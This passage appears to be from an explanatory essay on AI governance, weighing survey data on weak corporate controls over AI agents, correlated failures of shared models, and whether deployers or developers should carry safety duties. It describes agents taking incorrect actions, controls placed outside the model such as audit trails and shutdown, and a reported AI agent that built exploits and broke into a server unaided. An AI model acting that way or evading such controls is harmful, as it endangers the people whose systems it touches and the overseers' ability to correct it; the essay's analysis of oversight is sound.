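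Other surveys also find a gap between policy and control, but its size depends heavily on the question:

- In a survey by the audit firm Grant Thornton, nearly eight in ten executives said their company couldn't pass an AI governance audit, according to Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026).
- Of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% saw a gap in how their organisation approves and controls AI, as Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports.
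- Of 235 security leaders at large companies, 95% doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of AI agents, Dataconomy reports. Saviynt, which co-produced the survey, sells software for managing access.

Deployers' ethics and governance leaders may also lack the authority to halt an unsafe AI project. Only half of the firms in an EY poll of 500 technology leaders gave them that authority, according to Quinn, in *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* In the same poll, EY (2026) found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight, so even leaders who can halt a project may not know it exists.

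In December 2026, EY published a larger survey with the research firm Oxford Economics, covering 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that agents could initiate financial transactions at 21% of the organisations. At 99% of them, agents had caused at least one problem or near miss in the past year that someone had to deal with. EY didn't assess severity, so these could range from a misdirected email to a large loss.

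The same survey provides some evidence on whether broad controls work. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. The first group is small, at about 105 organisations (6% of 1,754), and they may have done better because they are well run in other ways.

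Organisations with these controls were also more willing to let agents make financial transactions without prior approval (54% compared with 33%). That may be a sensible use of better controls, but it reduces the benefit to the public. If a bank halves the share of bad payments that get through but then lets its assistant make twice as many payments, it causes as much harm as before.

### The weakest company

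The average adoption rate of a safety control is a poor guide to protection when an attacker can choose which company to target. Suppose 98% of companies have a particular control, each independently of the others, and an attacker looks at 100 of them. The chance that all 100 have it is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of finding at least one company without it. To bring that chance down to 10%, about 99.9% of companies would need the control.

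Companies with the control aren't completely safe either. If it stops 90% of attempts and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. A bank that blocks an account after the second suspicious request does much better than this, which is a good reason to keep logs and read them promptly.

The harm from one weak company depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster who gets into a careless bank's assistant can steal from that bank's customers, but other banks' controls still protect theirs. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only one company that offers the model without adequate checks, however careful the others are. If the model can be downloaded, that person can run it without going through a deployer.

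### Many companies, one model

The opposite problem arises when many careful companies depend on the same model. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same year is less than one in ten million. If every failure comes from a fault in a model they all use, there is a 1% chance that all 100 banks have one together. Both cases average one failure a year, but the second is much harder for customers, regulators and the supplier to handle.

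Each bank's emergency plan may also assume that the others are working normally. A bank that switches off its assistant can send customers to its telephone staff or move to another supplier. If 100 banks switch off their assistants on the same morning, the alternative supplier may have no spare capacity, and a customer who can't reach one bank may not be able to reach another.

Using several models reduces this risk, but perhaps by less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A second model is therefore a useful check on the first, but a fixed spending limit is more independent.

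### Who should carry the main duty

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a prominent case for relying on deployers in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He argues that companies should treat AI models like employees with access to important systems, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control without being malicious. A supplier's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for what a model does on its behalf. In his words, companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

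His proposal puts the controls outside the model, where the model can't change them. The company decides what the model can access, keeps tamper-proof records that people can read, and tests how the whole system handles attacks and failures. No model verifies its own work, and no important outcome depends on a single model. An authorised person can always pause or shut down a model mid-task. The bank's refund program follows the same approach and would work even if nobody could explain the model's behaviour.

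Nadella repeated the argument in November at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event, saying that each agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, draws a comparison with banking, where even a brilliant analyst can't sign on the treasury account unless someone else grants that right and records it in a register. Neely thinks few companies keep such a register for their AI agents.

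Critics reply that this is a convenient position for a company that sells AI. According to The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026), the proposal leaves buyers with the cost and the liability. A large bank can pay for separate controls and regular tests, but a small retailer may have no one who understands them. Even large companies may lack this knowledge. When EY (2025) asked top executives to match five AI risks with suitable controls, an average of only 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11%.

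The criticism is fair about the cost, but Nadella also wants developers to make models' reasoning visible, which he calls non-negotiable, and companies to disclose failures promptly, including which controls failed. The bank can't get either from its supplier by writing a better policy. His comparison with employees also has limits. A bank can interview an applicant and call former employers, and one clerk's dishonesty doesn't spread to other banks, whereas a flaw in a shared model can affect every bank that uses it at the same time.

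The main argument for putting the duty on developers is that a fix to a hosted model protects every company that uses it, including those that have never read an AI policy. In the coverage model, a deployer control that stops 90% of dangerous events must be in place in about 56% of deployments to match a developer's fix that stops half of them everywhere. Developers also know more about the model and can test for dangerous capabilities before anyone else has access.

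Deployers' controls also don't apply to attackers who use their own AI. Neely describes a report from Google about an AI agent that read security patches, built working exploits and broke into a server without human direction. A bank can defend its servers against such an agent, but only the developer or a government might have prevented the attacker from getting it.

Those who favour relying on deployers can answer that developers fail too, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. Developers also can't judge every use. A £400 refund may be correct at one bank and fraudulent at another, and a developer that tried to tell the two apart would need far more access to customers' records than most people would want. If developers were solely responsible for safety, deployers would also have less reason to limit what their agents can do.

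In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This principle helps to divide safety work between AI deployers and developers. If a bank's assistant has unlimited payment rights, the bank should be responsible, because it can set a limit in an afternoon. If a model helps people design weapons, the developer should be responsible, because otherwise thousands of deployers would have to build the same safeguard, and people could turn to whichever deployer had the weakest one. Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI risk experts points to a similar division.

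Governments are needed mainly for the companies that neither side can persuade. A bank has little reason to pay for controls that protect strangers, and a developer may lose customers if its safeguards are stricter than a competitor's. A legal minimum can address both problems, but it can take a long time to come into force, as the EU's delay to its rules for high-risk systems shows. Even once it is in force, a regulator can't inspect every deployment, and the weakest-company calculation shows how much a few gaps can matter.

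Suppliers can close some of those gaps through default settings. They could deliver agents without the right to make payments, delete records or change their own permissions, so that a company would have to grant each right deliberately. Replit's automatic separation of test and live databases is one such default, and its customers benefit without having to write a policy or hire anyone.
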